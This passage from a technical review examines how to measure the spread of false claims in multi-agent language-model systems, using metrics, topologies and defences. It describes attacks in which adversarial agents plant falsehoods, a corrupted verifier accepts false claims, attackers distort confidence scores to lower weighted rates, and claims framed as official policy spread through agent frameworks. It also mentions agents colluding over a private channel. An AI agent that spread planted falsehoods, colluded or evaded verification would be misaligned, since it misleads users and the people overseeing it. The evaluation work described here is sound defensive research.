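In the contract example, the mean rate among honest agents was 8%. Suppose the two misled agents each state the false date with a confidence of 0.95 and their four true claims with 0.6. Each then has a weighted rate of 28.4%, and the mean over the five honest agents rises to 11.3%, above the 10% tolerance. If they make the same claims but give the false date a confidence of 0.3 and the true claims 0.9, the mean falls to 3.1%.

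Weighting is useful only if the confidence scores reflect accuracy, and how well they do may vary by model. In one of Jamshidi's comparisons, GPT-5.3 had an average confidence of 90.2% and an accuracy of 78.1%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 94.4% and 91.8%. Two tables in the preprint also conflict on how confidence relates to error. In one, covering 960 samples, the hallucination rate falls steadily from 11.8% at low confidence to 6.4% at very high confidence. In the other, covering 31,608 samples, the rate is 6.0% at low confidence, 13.7% at high confidence and 3.4% at very high confidence.

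Weighting by confidence gives an attacker another way to influence the score. Jamshidi's threat model allows the adversary to distort the confidence attached to false claims. An attack that made honest agents repeat a falsehood hesitantly would lower the weighted rate even if just as many agents repeated it. The unweighted rate is therefore the safer main measure, with the weighted rate reported alongside it.

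### Failure of belief or failure of outcome

Here, an agent's "belief" is a claim that it asserts or relies on. *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, preprint first released in February 2026) found that false beliefs and bad outcomes do not always rise together. In one of its simulated tasks, agents represent people who need to schedule meetings, and the group earns a joint reward that depends on attendance. Adversarial agents spread a false claim about one participant, for example that this person is away all week. Belief in the claim rose roughly linearly with the number of adversaries, while joint reward was less sensitive to their number, probably because the false claim directly affects only the meetings that this person should attend.

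In a variant, each adversary spread a false claim about a different participant. Joint reward generally fell as the number of adversaries grew, but belief often stayed low in the fully connected and star networks. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that agents in these networks could check a claim with others at most two links away. Measuring only belief could therefore have missed much of the harm in the variant, and measuring only reward would have understated how far the falsehood spread in the original experiment.

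The main argument for a belief criterion is that a correct answer can depend on luck. In the contract example, three agents give the correct date and three give the false one. If the aggregator is a majority vote that includes the attacker, the vote is tied, and the system answers correctly only because of its tie-breaking rule. If one more honest agent switches, the false date wins. An outcome score of zero failures doesn't show how close the system came to failing. Agents may also save a false belief in shared memory and use it in a later task, or act on it before the aggregator answers.

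Defining failure by outcome also has advantages. Users receive the delivered answer, and the guarantee a system must meet often covers only that answer. A tester can usually check an outcome without deciding what each agent believes. Agents also don't always act on what they write, so their messages can be a poor guide to their behaviour. In a separate test with 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without asking them to collude. In conversations scored by a model, signs of collusion increased, but the pair gained no detectable advantage from its actions. This experiment concerned collusion rather than false belief.

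The change in overall accuracy can also understate how often discussion makes a correct group wrong. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, had three copies of the same model answer multiple-choice questions, discuss them and answer again, with no adversary present. They define a collapse as a change from a correct majority to a wrong one, and a correction as the reverse. In one set of 200 questions, accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 75.5%, because five corrections offset most of the six collapses. If failure means that interaction turned a correct group answer into a false one, the failure rate should be the six collapses divided by the 152 questions on which the majority began correct, or 3.9%.

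Whether to count false beliefs or false outcomes should depend on what the tester wants to protect. For a system that only answers questions, the natural main criterion is whether the delivered answer is false, and the prevalence of the false belief among honest agents can serve as a warning measure. If agents write to shared memory or act along the way, a false belief can do harm before any final answer exists, so prevalence deserves equal weight. Xie and colleagues formally define a successful attack as one that either significantly raises prevalence or makes the final result less correct. This definition covers both kinds of harm, but a single success rate based on it wouldn't show which had occurred. The success rates they report measure only whether the planted error reached the final product.

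### Ground truth and errors by the judge

Every criterion so far assumes that someone knows which claims are false. A tester who plants a false claim already knows it is false and only has to detect which agents adopt it. Xie and colleagues plant an outdated notice about a change of data source. But this kind of test misses falsehoods that the agents invent themselves, including new ones they derive from the planted claim.

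A simulation can also supply the truth. The software in *Colosseum* stores each participant's real availability, so the false claim can be checked against it. When all agents could see an unchangeable record of the target's availability, acceptance of the claim fell from 8 of 40 cases to none, although the adversaries sent about as many false messages as before.

For open-ended answers, a model usually has to judge the claims, and its mistakes can make up much of the measured rate. Suppose that a share $p$ of all claims is false, and that the judge marks a share $s$ of the false claims and wrongly marks a share $f$ of the others. The rate it reports is

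$$r = s\,p + f\,(1-p), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{r-f}{s-f}.$$

Jamshidi compared the automated judge with two human annotators on 1,000 claims and reports a recall (the share of relevant cases that the judge found) of 91.4% and a false-positive rate of 4.1%. If these figures refer to the detection of false claims and apply to the whole collection, the measured rate of 6.5% corresponds to a true rate of only about 2.8%. About three in five of the claims marked false would actually be true, because true claims are so much more common that even a low error rate on them produces many false positives.

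This calculation uses the published figures as given, but they are not fully consistent. A recall of 91.4% implies that the judge missed 8.6% of cases, but the reported false-negative rate is 5.7%. A judge that wrongly marks 4.1% of true claims should report a hallucination rate of at least about 4% even when every claim is true, yet the preprint gives rates of 1.8% and 0.6% for clean runs in two different tables. It also states that hallucination was less frequent on TriviaQA than on TruthfulQA, but its claim counts give 7.1% for TriviaQA and 6.1% for TruthfulQA. The definitions are still useful, but the measured rates need independent replication before anyone uses them as a benchmark.

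Some of the judge's errors cancel when the tester compares an attacked group with a clean one. If $s$ and $f$ are the same in both groups, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by $s-f$, or about 0.87 with the figures above. But an attack may produce more plausible or more confident falsehoods, which the judge may miss more often, so people should check a sample of marked and unmarked claims from each group. If the attack can reach the system's own verifier, the tester also needs a separate judge, because a corrupted verifier could lower the measured rate while false content spreads.

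How well a judge agrees with people also depends on the question it is asked. Nakamura and colleagues compared their collusion judge with three people on 36 conversations, using a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation was 0.67 for whether collusion occurred, but 0.37 for whether agents tried to tamper with decisions in other channels. The people also agreed less with one another on the second question. Deciding whether an agent silently relies on a claim may be similarly difficult, so a test of adoption should report how well human annotators agree.

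Using fixed rules instead of a model doesn't remove the problem. Li, Liu and Yuen use software to extract each agent's chosen letter. If it finds no clearly stated answer, it takes the last valid letter in the text. Without this fallback, 55 of the 957 debates that could still be labelled (5.7%) changed category, for example from "collapse" to "preserved". By comparison, collapses made up only 3.7% of all debates in the study. The software also breaks ties alphabetically, which it did in 9.9% of the majority votes in the subset they checked. In the contract example, such a rule would turn an outcome failure into a success, or the reverse, depending on the order of the date options.

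## Measuring whether false content grows or dies out over rounds

If 9% of a group's claims are false after the last round, that share may have risen from 4% or fallen from 15%. To find out which, a tester has to measure every round and estimate how much false content passes from one agent to the next. Jamshidi's preprint, released in June 2026 and revised since, uses four measures for this. Each can mislead if reported alone, and some of the published values contradict one another.

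### From one message to a model of the group

The model starts with a single link. When agent $j$ sends a message to agent $i$, Jamshidi sets the probability that $i$ takes up the claim at

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(\beta_1 c_j - \beta_2 D_{ij} + \beta_3 S_{ij}),$$

where $c_j$ is the sender's confidence, $D_{ij}$ is the disagreement between the two agents, and $S_{ij}$ is a score for their positions in the network. The function $\sigma$ converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the three $\beta$ values set how much each factor counts. As an illustration, take weights of 2, 2 and 1, a disagreement of 0.6 and a position score of zero. A sender with a confidence of 0.9 then has a 65% chance of passing on its claim, and one with a confidence of 0.5 has a 45% chance.

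The probabilities for all pairs of agents form a matrix $P$, in which row $i$ lists the influences on agent $i$ and a missing link counts as zero. The group's false content then changes from round to round according to

$$H^{(t+1)} = P^{(t)}H^{(t)} + \varepsilon^{(t)},$$

where $H^{(t)}$ lists the agents' hallucination rates in round $t$ and $\varepsilon^{(t)}$ lists the new errors. Suppose an agent has two neighbours, each with a rate of 10%, and the probabilities on the two links are 0.4 and 0.3. The agent inherits a rate of 4% from one and 3% from the other. If it adds 2% of its own, its next rate is 9%.

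The sum works only while false claims are rare. Five neighbours, each with a false-claim rate of 50% and a link probability of 0.5, would give an agent an impossible rate of 125%. Xie and colleagues likewise derive their growth threshold for the early stage, when few agents hold the false claim.

It is also unclear whether $P$ measures adoption of false claims or only exposure to them. In Jamshidi's algorithm, agent $j$'s message enters agent $i$'s context with probability $P_{ij}$. Agent $i$ can read a false claim there and reject it, so a matrix built this way measures exposure. To measure adoption, a tester has to record how often agents repeat a false claim that their context contains. Jamshidi defines the probability of such repetition as a separate quantity.

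### Four measures of growth

With $N$ agents and $T$ rounds, the four measures are as follows.

| Measure | Formula | Intended reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification factor | $\sum_i H_i^{(T)} \big/ \sum_i H_i^{(1)}$ | Above 1, the last round contains more false content than the first |
| Propagation resistance | $1 - \frac{1}{TN}\sum_t\sum_i H_i^{(t)}$ | Higher values mean less false content over the whole run |
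| Reproduction number | $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\sum_j P_{ij}$ | Above 1, false content sustains itself |
| Spectral radius | $\rho(P)$, the largest absolute eigenvalue of $P$ | Above 1, false content grows in the long run |

The amplification factor and propagation resistance come directly from the observed rates, while the reproduction number and spectral radius depend on an estimate of $P$. The reproduction number is the mean row sum of $P$, or the average total influence that an agent receives. The spectral radius is the factor by which false content grows or shrinks per round in the long run if $P$ stays the same and no new errors arise.

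The amplification factor is a ratio, so it doesn't show how much false content a group produces. A group whose hallucination rate rises from 0.5% to 1% has a factor of 2, and so does one whose rate rises from 20% to 40%. In Jamshidi's comparison of methods, a single agent has a hallucination rate of 13.1% and an amplification factor of 1.00, while the undefended group has a lower rate, 11.8%, but a factor of 1.34. Judged by the factor alone, the single agent looks better, even though its hallucination rate is higher.

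Including the attacker also distorts the ratio, because its constant output pulls the ratio towards 1 and hides most of the spread. In an illustrative group of six, the compromised agent makes only false claims throughout, while each honest agent's rate of false claims rises from 2% to 10%. The sum of the six rates rises from 1.1 to 1.5, which gives an amplification factor of 1.36, compared with 5 for the honest agents alone.

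Propagation resistance is one minus the mean hallucination rate, so a tester who reports the rate can leave resistance out. In seven of the eight rows of Jamshidi's main table of attacks, the resistance equals one minus the reported rate to three decimal places. For example, a rate of 0.145 appears next to a resistance of 0.855.

### What happened under attack

Jamshidi had groups of six agents answer the 1,317 questions over five rounds. The main topologies were a ring, a fully connected network and a scale-free network, in which a few hubs have many links and the rest have few. The design lists GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the models, but some results are for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max.

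The amount of data is also hard to reconcile with the design. Six agents answering every question for five rounds would produce 39,510 outputs in a single pass, and Jamshidi describes 100 runs of each configuration, but the preprint's claim-level data cover only 31,608 outputs.

There were three attacks. In the seeded attack, one compromised agent planted false claims in the first round. In the coordinated attack, two compromised agents planted false claims that supported each other. The third attack corrupted the verifier so that it tended to accept false claims. Each arrow in the table goes from the value without Jamshidi's defence to the value with it.

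| Attack | Planted share of claims | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.6% → 0.4% | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.04 → 0.03 |
| Two coordinated agents | 8.3% | 9.4% → 6.3% | 1.12 → 0.92 | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| One seeded agent | 10.4% | 12.8% → 8.1% | 1.28 → 1.02 | 1.05 → 0.82 |
| Corrupted verifier | 12.1% | 14.5% → 9.4% | 1.45 → 1.12 | 1.21 → 0.91 |

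One seeded agent did more harm than two coordinated ones on every measure, even though two agents that confirm each other's claims should be more persuasive. The single agent also planted more false claims, 2,720 against the pair's 2,185. In all three attacks, the undefended hallucination rate was between 1.1 and 1.2 times the planted share, so the number of planted claims may explain most of the ranking. A fair comparison of one attacker with two would keep that number the same. If the rates include the planted claims, subtracting them leaves only 1.1 percentage points for the coordinated attack and 2.4 for each of the others.

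The amplification factors don't match the preprint's round-by-round rates. Under the seeded attack, the rate rises from 8.2% in round one to 14.6% in round five, a ratio of 1.78, but the reported factor is 1.28. The same calculation gives 1.58 for the coordinated attack, where the reported factor is 1.12, and 1.84 for the corrupted verifier, where it is 1.45. Averaging the ratios from separate runs gives a different result from dividing the average rates, which might explain the gap. Testers who report an amplification factor should say which method they used.

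The reproduction numbers vary between tables too. For clean runs, one table gives 0.04 and another 0.34. An agent working alone also gets 0.34, although it has no neighbour to influence.

### Network shapes and the defence

In an appendix, Jamshidi extends the comparison from the main three topologies to five, adding a random network and a small-world network, which is a ring with some links rerouted as shortcuts. The arrows again point from the undefended group to the defended group.

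| Topology | Hallucination rate | Amplification factor | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 9.1% → 5.2% | 1.18 → 0.94 | 0.86 → 0.61 |
| Random | 10.8% → 6.4% | 1.29 → 1.00 | 1.01 → 0.74 |
| Small-world | 11.6% → 6.9% | 1.33 → 1.03 | 1.07 → 0.78 |
| Fully connected | 12.6% → 7.3% | 1.37 → 1.01 | 1.13 → 0.81 |
| Scale-free | 13.9% → 8.6% | 1.45 → 1.12 | 1.21 → 0.92 |

Without the defence, all three measures rank the networks in the same order, with the ring safest and the scale-free network worst. A scale-free network of six agents can hardly have more than one or two hubs, so the result may reflect the effect of hubs more than that of scale-free networks in general.

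Sur, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for Misinformation Propagation in Complex Networks*, reach nearly the opposite ranking without using language models. In their model, each link on the shortest path between two agents adds a small random error to what one perceives about the other. Scale-free networks keep distortion low because their hubs shorten paths, while regular lattices, of which a ring is the simplest, distort the most. Sur and colleagues measure how accurately information arrives, whereas Jamshidi measures how much false content the group ends up with. Short paths preserve a true message, but they also carry a planted falsehood to more agents.

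The effect of adding links between agents depends on whether each link's influence stays fixed or shrinks as links are added. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) compares the two cases. If each link carries a fixed amount of influence, an agent with more links spreads more false content. If each sender instead divides a fixed total of influence among its recipients, adding links doesn't change the growth threshold.

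Jamshidi's results give a reproduction number of 0.86 for the ring and 1.13 for the fully connected group. If the ring's links run both ways, each agent has two neighbours, which works out to 0.43 per link. In the fully connected group, where each agent has five neighbours, the number would be 2.15 if each link carried the same influence as in the ring, and 0.86 if each sender's total influence stayed fixed. The reported value falls between these two and works out to about 0.23 per link, roughly half the ring's figure.

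Jamshidi's defence combines three mechanisms. It gives agent $i$ a trust weight of $1/(1+\lambda H_i^{(t-1)})$, so agents with more false claims in the previous round have less influence. An external verifier checks individual claims, and the system disables any agent whose rate of false claims exceeds a cut-off. Together, these lowered the average hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2%. Used alone, verification lowered it to 8.9%, trust weighting to 9.7% and disabling agents to 10.4%. In a separate statistical comparison, the full defence's reduction was 3.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.4 to 5.2), less than the 4.6 that these averages imply.

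The trust weights and the cut-off depend on measured hallucination rates, so if the verifier misses an agent's false claims, that agent keeps its influence. This is another reason to score the results with a separate judge.

Besides losing work, disabling agents can lower the amplification factor even when no remaining agent improves. With the strictest cut-off, a rate of 10%, the defence disabled an average of 1.92 of the six agents, and the amplification factor fell to 0.94. For illustration, if six agents each had a constant rate of 10%, disabling two and recording their rates as zero would give an amplification factor of 0.67. The tester should calculate the factor over agents active in both rounds and report the number disabled.

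### How the rate can rise with a reproduction number below 1

The undefended ring had more false content in round five than in round one (an amplification factor of 1.18), even though its reproduction number of 0.86 should mean that false content dies out. Both figures can be right because agents keep making new errors.

Suppose, as an illustration, that every agent in the ring has the same rate $h_t$, that 0.86 of it carries over to the next round, and that each agent adds new errors of 0.02 per round. Then

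$$h_{t+1} = 0.86\,h_t + 0.02.$$

Starting from 0.020, the rate rises to 0.037, 0.052, 0.065 and finally 0.076 in round five, an amplification factor of 3.8. After that it rises more slowly each round and levels off near $0.02/(1-0.86) = 0.143$, where new errors replace the ones that fade. The total grows even though each individual falsehood is dying out, because new ones arrive before the old ones have gone.

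The published ring values fit this pattern closely. If 9.1% is the final rate, an amplification factor of 1.18 means the initial rate was 7.7%. With a carry-over of 0.86, new errors of about 1.5 percentage points per round would produce that increase. The mean rate over the five rounds would then be 8.5%, which gives a propagation resistance of 0.915, compared with the 0.914 Jamshidi reports.

The same explanation applies to the defended groups. Jamshidi describes the fall in the average reproduction number from 1.08 to 0.81 as a shift to "controlled attenuation", but the average amplification factor with the defence is 1.08. The defence lowered the level and slowed the increase but did not reverse it.

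The error rate can therefore be high even when the reproduction number is below 1. With new errors of 0.02 per round, the long-run rate is 4% if the carry-over is 0.5 and 40% if it is 0.95. An attacker that plants claims in every round adds to the new errors and can keep the rate elevated indefinitely. To separate carry-over from new errors, a tester can plant one identifiable claim once and track only that claim. Running the agents disconnected gives a first estimate of how many errors they make on their own, although disagreement or longer contexts might change that number once they are connected.

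### Where the averages mislead

An average can hide a path along which false content grows. In the illustrative networks below, the number on each link is the probability that the receiving agent adopts the sender's claim.

| Six-agent network | Mean row sum | Spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| Ring, 0.43 in both directions | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Star, 0.5 in both directions | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Star, 0.9 from the hub and 0.1 to it | 0.83 | 0.67 |
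| One-way chain, 1 on every link | 0.83 | 0 |
| One-way pipeline, each agent reads all earlier ones, 0.5 on every link | 1.25 | 0 |

In the star with equal probabilities, the hub receives a total influence of 2.5 from its five neighbours, and each outer agent receives 0.5 from the hub. The mean is 5/6, or 0.83, so the reproduction number indicates decay. But if the hub starts with a rate of 10%, each outer agent has a rate of 5% in the next round, and together they give the hub 12.5% in the round after that. False content therefore grows by 25% every two rounds, an average of about 12% per round. The mean does not reflect this growth because the five outer agents have low row sums and outnumber the hub.

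Niu and colleagues prove that the spectral radius of an undirected network is at least the average number of neighbours. If influence is equal on every link and in both directions, the spectral radius is therefore at least the mean row sum. A mean above 1 then indicates growth, but when the mean is below 1, false content may either grow or die out. In a six-agent star, the spectral radius exceeds 1 when the adoption probability is above about 0.45, but the mean does so only above 0.6.

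The number of neighbours also limits the mean row sum, because no probability can exceed 1. A one-way chain of six agents has only five links, so its mean row sum cannot exceed 0.83. In the chain in the table, each agent always copies its predecessor, so a falsehood that starts at the first agent is certain to reach the last, but a tester who relied on the reproduction number would classify the system as safe.

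The spectral radius would be no better here. It is zero in any system where messages never return to an earlier agent, because a single falsehood eventually leaves the system, even if the last agent delivers it to the user. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) therefore treats the acyclic chain as a special case. For chains, it is more useful to measure the false content at each position, as *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) does. That study is by the same author as the collective-hallucination preprint.

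Even in a network with loops, a spectral radius below 1 doesn't rule out temporary growth. Jamshidi states that, without new errors, the overall size of $H^{(t)}$ is at most $\rho(P)^t$ times its initial size. This bound holds if influence is equal in both directions on every link, but not in general.

In the star where outer agents believe the hub with a probability of 0.9 and the hub believes them with a probability of 0.1, the spectral radius is 0.67. If the hub starts at 10% and the others at zero, the mean rate is 1.7%. One round later, the five outer agents are at 9% and the mean is 7.5%. Over the next three rounds, the mean falls to 0.8%, rises to 3.4% and falls to 0.3%. The amplification factor is 4.5 if the system stops after round two, when the mean is highest, and 0.2 if it stops after round five.

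Spectral radii from different papers may not be comparable. *Contagion Networks* (2026), which models how evaluators' preferences spread, sets each agent's influence on itself to 1. This choice alone makes the spectral radius at least 1, and any mutual influence raises it further. The preprint notes that subtracting the self-influence would give a more conventional threshold. A tester should state whether the matrix includes self-influence on its diagonal.

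### Counting the agents that adopt a claim

A tester can avoid some of these problems by planting one false claim and counting how many agents adopt it directly from its source. Niu and colleagues did this with six copies of grok-4.3 on 36 fictional tasks, each with two possible answers. They compared networks in which each agent had two, four or five neighbours.

| Neighbours per agent | Direct adopters, 36 tasks | Final share of other agents that adopted, 12 tasks |
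|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.667 | 20.0% |
| 4 | 1.333 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 1.667 | 33.3% |

In every network, one in three exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so the number of direct adopters rose in proportion to the number of neighbours. This is the assumption that each link has a fixed influence, and the protocol kept communication per link constant.

A value above 1 may also mean little in a small group. In the fully connected network, the source convinced 1.667 agents on average, which in a large population would suggest a growing outbreak. But the final share, a third of the other five agents, is also 1.667 agents, so the claim seems to have spread almost no further after the first step, when everyone had already seen it and most had rejected it. The final figures come from only 12 of the tasks, and the study is a preprint that tested one model, so the match between the first-step and final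 figures could be partly a coincidence.

Niu and colleagues found no sudden change at a growth factor of 1 either in their simulations of 32 agents. They counted an outbreak when at least seven agents came to assert the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a growth factor of 0.64, 19.6% with 1.20, and 58.4% with 2.4. They were uncommon but still possible when the factor was below 1, and many claims died out even when it was well above 1.

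The count also applies only to the system the tester measured. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which models the spread of rogue behaviour between agents, warns that limited capacity, repeated contacts and shared causes of failure can shift the threshold. It recommends estimating the reproduction number for each deployment instead of deriving it from a benchmark that measures harm after a single step.

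### When one believer is not enough

All the matrix measures assume that each additional believer adds the same amount of influence. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, tested how adoption depends on the number of believers. They told an agent that some of its ten peers accepted a prediction of the next day's temperature in Boston, and measured the probability that it would accept the prediction too. The probability followed an S-shaped curve, changing little with the first few believers and then rising steeply. For a plausible prediction, reaching 50% took three believers when the peers were experts and 9.4 (an interpolated value) when they were unreliable.

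Such a threshold can change which network looks safest. Suppose an agent tends to adopt a claim when at least 30% of its neighbours hold it. In a ring, one believer makes up half of each neighbour's contacts and will probably convince both neighbours. In a fully connected group of six, one believer makes up only a fifth of each other agent's contacts and will probably convince nobody. So Jamshidi's ranking, which puts the ring as safest, may not hold for claims that agents accept only after hearing them from several others.

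In simulated groups of 30 agents, Banerjee and Moghaddas also compared a clustered ring, in which an agent's neighbours are often neighbours of one another, with a nearly random network that had the same average number of links. In conditions where adoption was neither almost certain nor almost absent, the claim reached an average of 67% of agents in the clustered ring and 43% in the random network. Jamshidi's small ring has no such clusters if each agent has only two neighbours, so this result doesn't directly contradict the ranking, but it does show that the number of links is not enough to predict spread.

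Near the threshold, runs under identical conditions split into two groups, one ending with most agents believing the claim and the other with few. A mean over all runs would hide this split.

Removing the source did not reverse a consensus either. Banerjee and Moghaddas gradually added agents that always believed the claim, then gradually removed them. Once the whole group had adopted the claim, it kept believing it, whereas a linear model with a spectral radius below 1 would predict that the belief fades. The experiment used small models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which gave one-word answers about a prediction they could not check. Agents with access to evidence might abandon a false claim more readily, but a test that ends while the attacker is still active can't show whether they do.

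### What to report together

The most informative result is the honest agents' hallucination rate in each round, plotted alongside the rate for disconnected agents. The two curves show how high the rate is, whether it is rising or falling, and how much interaction contributes to it, and a reader can calculate the amplification factor from them. For each round, the tester should also state the number of planted claims and the number of silent or disabled agents.

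To measure spread, the tester should follow one planted claim and report how many agents saw it, how many adopted it directly from the source, and how many held it at the end. The tester should report the number of direct adopters with a margin of uncertainty and the number of neighbours per agent, because an average of 0.8 adopters out of two neighbours means something different from 0.8 out of five. If the network has loops and there are enough runs to estimate $P$, the tester can also report the spectral radius of $P$, $P$ itself, and the largest increase in any single round. For a one-way pipeline, the tester should report the rate at each position instead of the spectral radius.

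Every average should be reported with the share of runs in which the claim reached half of the honest agents. The test should also continue for several rounds after the adversary stops. If the claim is still spreading or holding steady at the end of those rounds, the agents are sustaining it themselves.

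## When interaction spreads false content and when it corrects it

Published experiments give conflicting results on what happens to false content once other agents read it. In Jamshidi's study of sequential chains, answers contained less hallucination after one agent passed them to the next. Xie and colleagues planted one false claim in six widely used agent frameworks (software for building multi-agent systems), and in five of them every agent adopted it. Much of this conflict is due to differences in where the false content came from, how much authority it carried and what the later agents had to do.

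### Refining a text and inheriting an instruction

Jamshidi ran 500 chains in ten subject areas with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct. Each agent refined the previous agent's answer. In chains of three, the hallucination score fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Factual accuracy also fell, from 0.789 to 0.769, perhaps because the later agents worked partly by deleting claims. For example, if an answer has eight true claims and two unsupported ones, deleting both unsupported claims and one true claim cuts the unsupported share from 20% to zero but leaves the reader with one fact fewer. Du and colleagues similarly found that debating agents left out facts they disagreed about.

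Nobody planted these errors, and every agent's job was to improve the text. The chain also gave each answer two extra rounds of editing, and a single agent revising its own work twice might have done equally well.

The threat model of Xie and colleagues covers both accidental errors and an outside attacker. The attacker can write into user prompts, retrieved documents and messages between agents, and knows which agents read which. It cannot see the model's weights, change hidden system instructions, run code on the host or tamper with training. But to compare frameworks under equal conditions, the researchers put the false claim in the first agent's system instructions, which this attacker cannot change.

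In chain frameworks, the claim advanced one agent at a time. In star frameworks, it jumped to all the workers once the hub adopted it, and in fully connected ones, it reached nearly every agent within three message steps. Reviewers and quality-assurance agents did not reliably stop it. The table shows the values Xie and colleagues fitted to the observed spread.

| Topology | Chance that one believing neighbour convinces an agent | Chance of dropping the claim, per round | Final share of agents |
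|---|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 | 100% |
| Chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92.0% |
| Layers with sideways links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82.3% |
| Fully connected | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98.2% |

In their model, each believing neighbour makes a separate attempt to pass the claim on. An agent with $k$ such neighbours therefore adopts it with probability

$$1-(1-\beta)^k,$$

where $\beta$ is the value in the second column. In the fully connected group, one believing neighbour convinces an agent only 37% of the time, but three do so 75% of the time and five 90% of the time. Since agents almost never dropped the claim after adopting it, even this weak influence eventually reached nearly everyone.

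How far a claim spread also depended on where it started. In both star frameworks, a claim that started at the hub reached all agents, while one that started at a worker reached 15.9% of them in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

In a second experiment, which stayed within the threat model, Xie and colleagues inserted the false claim through ordinary messages and checked whether it reached the final product. It usually did when the message presented it as official policy, but often did not when it was stated plainly. Across three kinds of task in LangChain, a plainly stated claim reached the final product in 0% to 3.3% of runs, compared with 85.0% to 96.7% for the same kind of claim presented as official policy. MetaGPT was more susceptible to the plain claim (5.0% to 46.7%), and CrewAI was less susceptible to the official one (31.7% to 51.7%).

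### One, two or three misinformed agents

An agent that has read something false can also mislead others without any attacker. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) gave a false passage to none, one, two or all three members of a group, which then debated for up to five turns. The questions tested common sense, factual knowledge and moral judgment, and the models were Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. In the baseline, the same number of agents read the passage, but the three copies of the same model answered separately and the majority answer was used.

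The false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. Irrelevant or empty text lowered it by at most 6 points in all but one case, so the false content caused the drop rather than the extra length. The next table compares the debating groups with the baseline.

| Agents that read the false passage | Accuracy of debate compared with separate answers and a vote |
|---|---|
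| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions when the debate ended in a vote |
| Two or three | Up to 24 points better with a vote and 29 when the last speaker decided, but about 7 points worse for Llama on common sense |

Groups of three with one misinformed agent usually did well because the other two agents outvoted it, which they could have done without discussion. Discussion seldom corrected the misinformed agent. In groups of five, only 10% to 36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer ended with the right one.

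The misinformed agent caused more switches per debate (0.17 to 0.53) than a dissenting peer that had not read the passage (0.03 to 0.15) because it disagreed with the others far more often. In any given disagreement, the others were no more likely to adopt its answer than another dissenter's. They adopted its answer far more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0% to 17%).

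Debate also helped when all three agents had read the passage, which is harder to explain because none of them had better information to offer. The separate copies used as a baseline had read the passage too, but they answered once and used 900 to 4,800 tokens (small units of text) per question, whereas debating groups answered over several turns and used 10,000 to 50,000. Part of the gain may therefore come from having more turns to reconsider, which could have helped the agents without any debate. These effect sizes also apply only to potent misinformation, because the debates used passages that two judge models had confirmed as misleading. On questions with two options, those passages did three to seven times as much damage as the others.

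### How often agents change their minds alone

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured these changes of answer directly. Five copies of GPT-4o separately answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. They disagreed on 1,048. Second-round data exist for 1,040 of these, giving 5,200 agent-question pairs.

Each agent then answered again in three parallel runs, starting each time from its own first answer. In the self-reflection run, it reconsidered without seeing the other agents' answers. In the stance-only run, it saw their answers, and in the full-reasoning run, it saw their answers and reasons. Agents changed their answers in 36.98% of cases after self-reflection, 46.85% after seeing stances and 50.56% after seeing full reasoning. Agents working alone therefore made almost three quarters as many changes as agents that saw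 full reasoning, so a tester with only the full-reasoning run might have wrongly credited all the changes to discussion.

Hao and colleagues count a change as strict conformity only if the agent kept its answer in the self-reflection run but switched to a peer's answer in the stance-only run. They sort all 5,200 pairs as follows.

| What the agent did | Pairs | Share | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
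|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed without seeing peers | 1,923 | 37.0% | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 960 | 18.5% | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Adopted a peer's answer only after seeing the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% | 166 | 146 | 175 |
| Another pattern | 143 | 2.8% | | | |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% | | | |

The share of conformity depends on the denominator. Conformity accounted for 18.5% of all pairs, 29.3% of the 3,277 pairs that were stable under self-reflection, and 39.4% of the 2,436 changes in the stance-only run. In 55.1% of those changes, the agent also changed its answer when alone, though not necessarily to the same one.

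Even the strict definition may include some chance changes. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when neutrally asked to answer again and 16.7% when explicitly asked to reconsider. An agent that kept its answer in one self-reflection run might have changed it in another. If such a change happens to match a peer's answer, it counts as conformity. Repeating each run several times would show how often this happens.

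Reading other agents' reasoning made individual agents more accurate than self-reflection did, but it didn't make the majority vote more accurate. On the disputed questions, the average agent was right 42.17% of the time after self-reflection and 45.87% after reading the others' reasoning. Over all 4,900 questions, the majority vote was right 76.22% of the time before any revision and 77.35% after either kind. The majority was right on 107 questions only after agents read each other's reasoning, and on another 107 only after self-reflection. Reading the others' reasoning also used 57% more tokens than self-reflection.

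Other models vary widely in how often they change their answers when alone. On the same benchmark, self-reflection changed 11.91% of answers for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.07% for Qwen3-Plus. Without this control, a tester could think a model was conforming to other agents when its answers were simply unstable.

### Repetition taken as evidence

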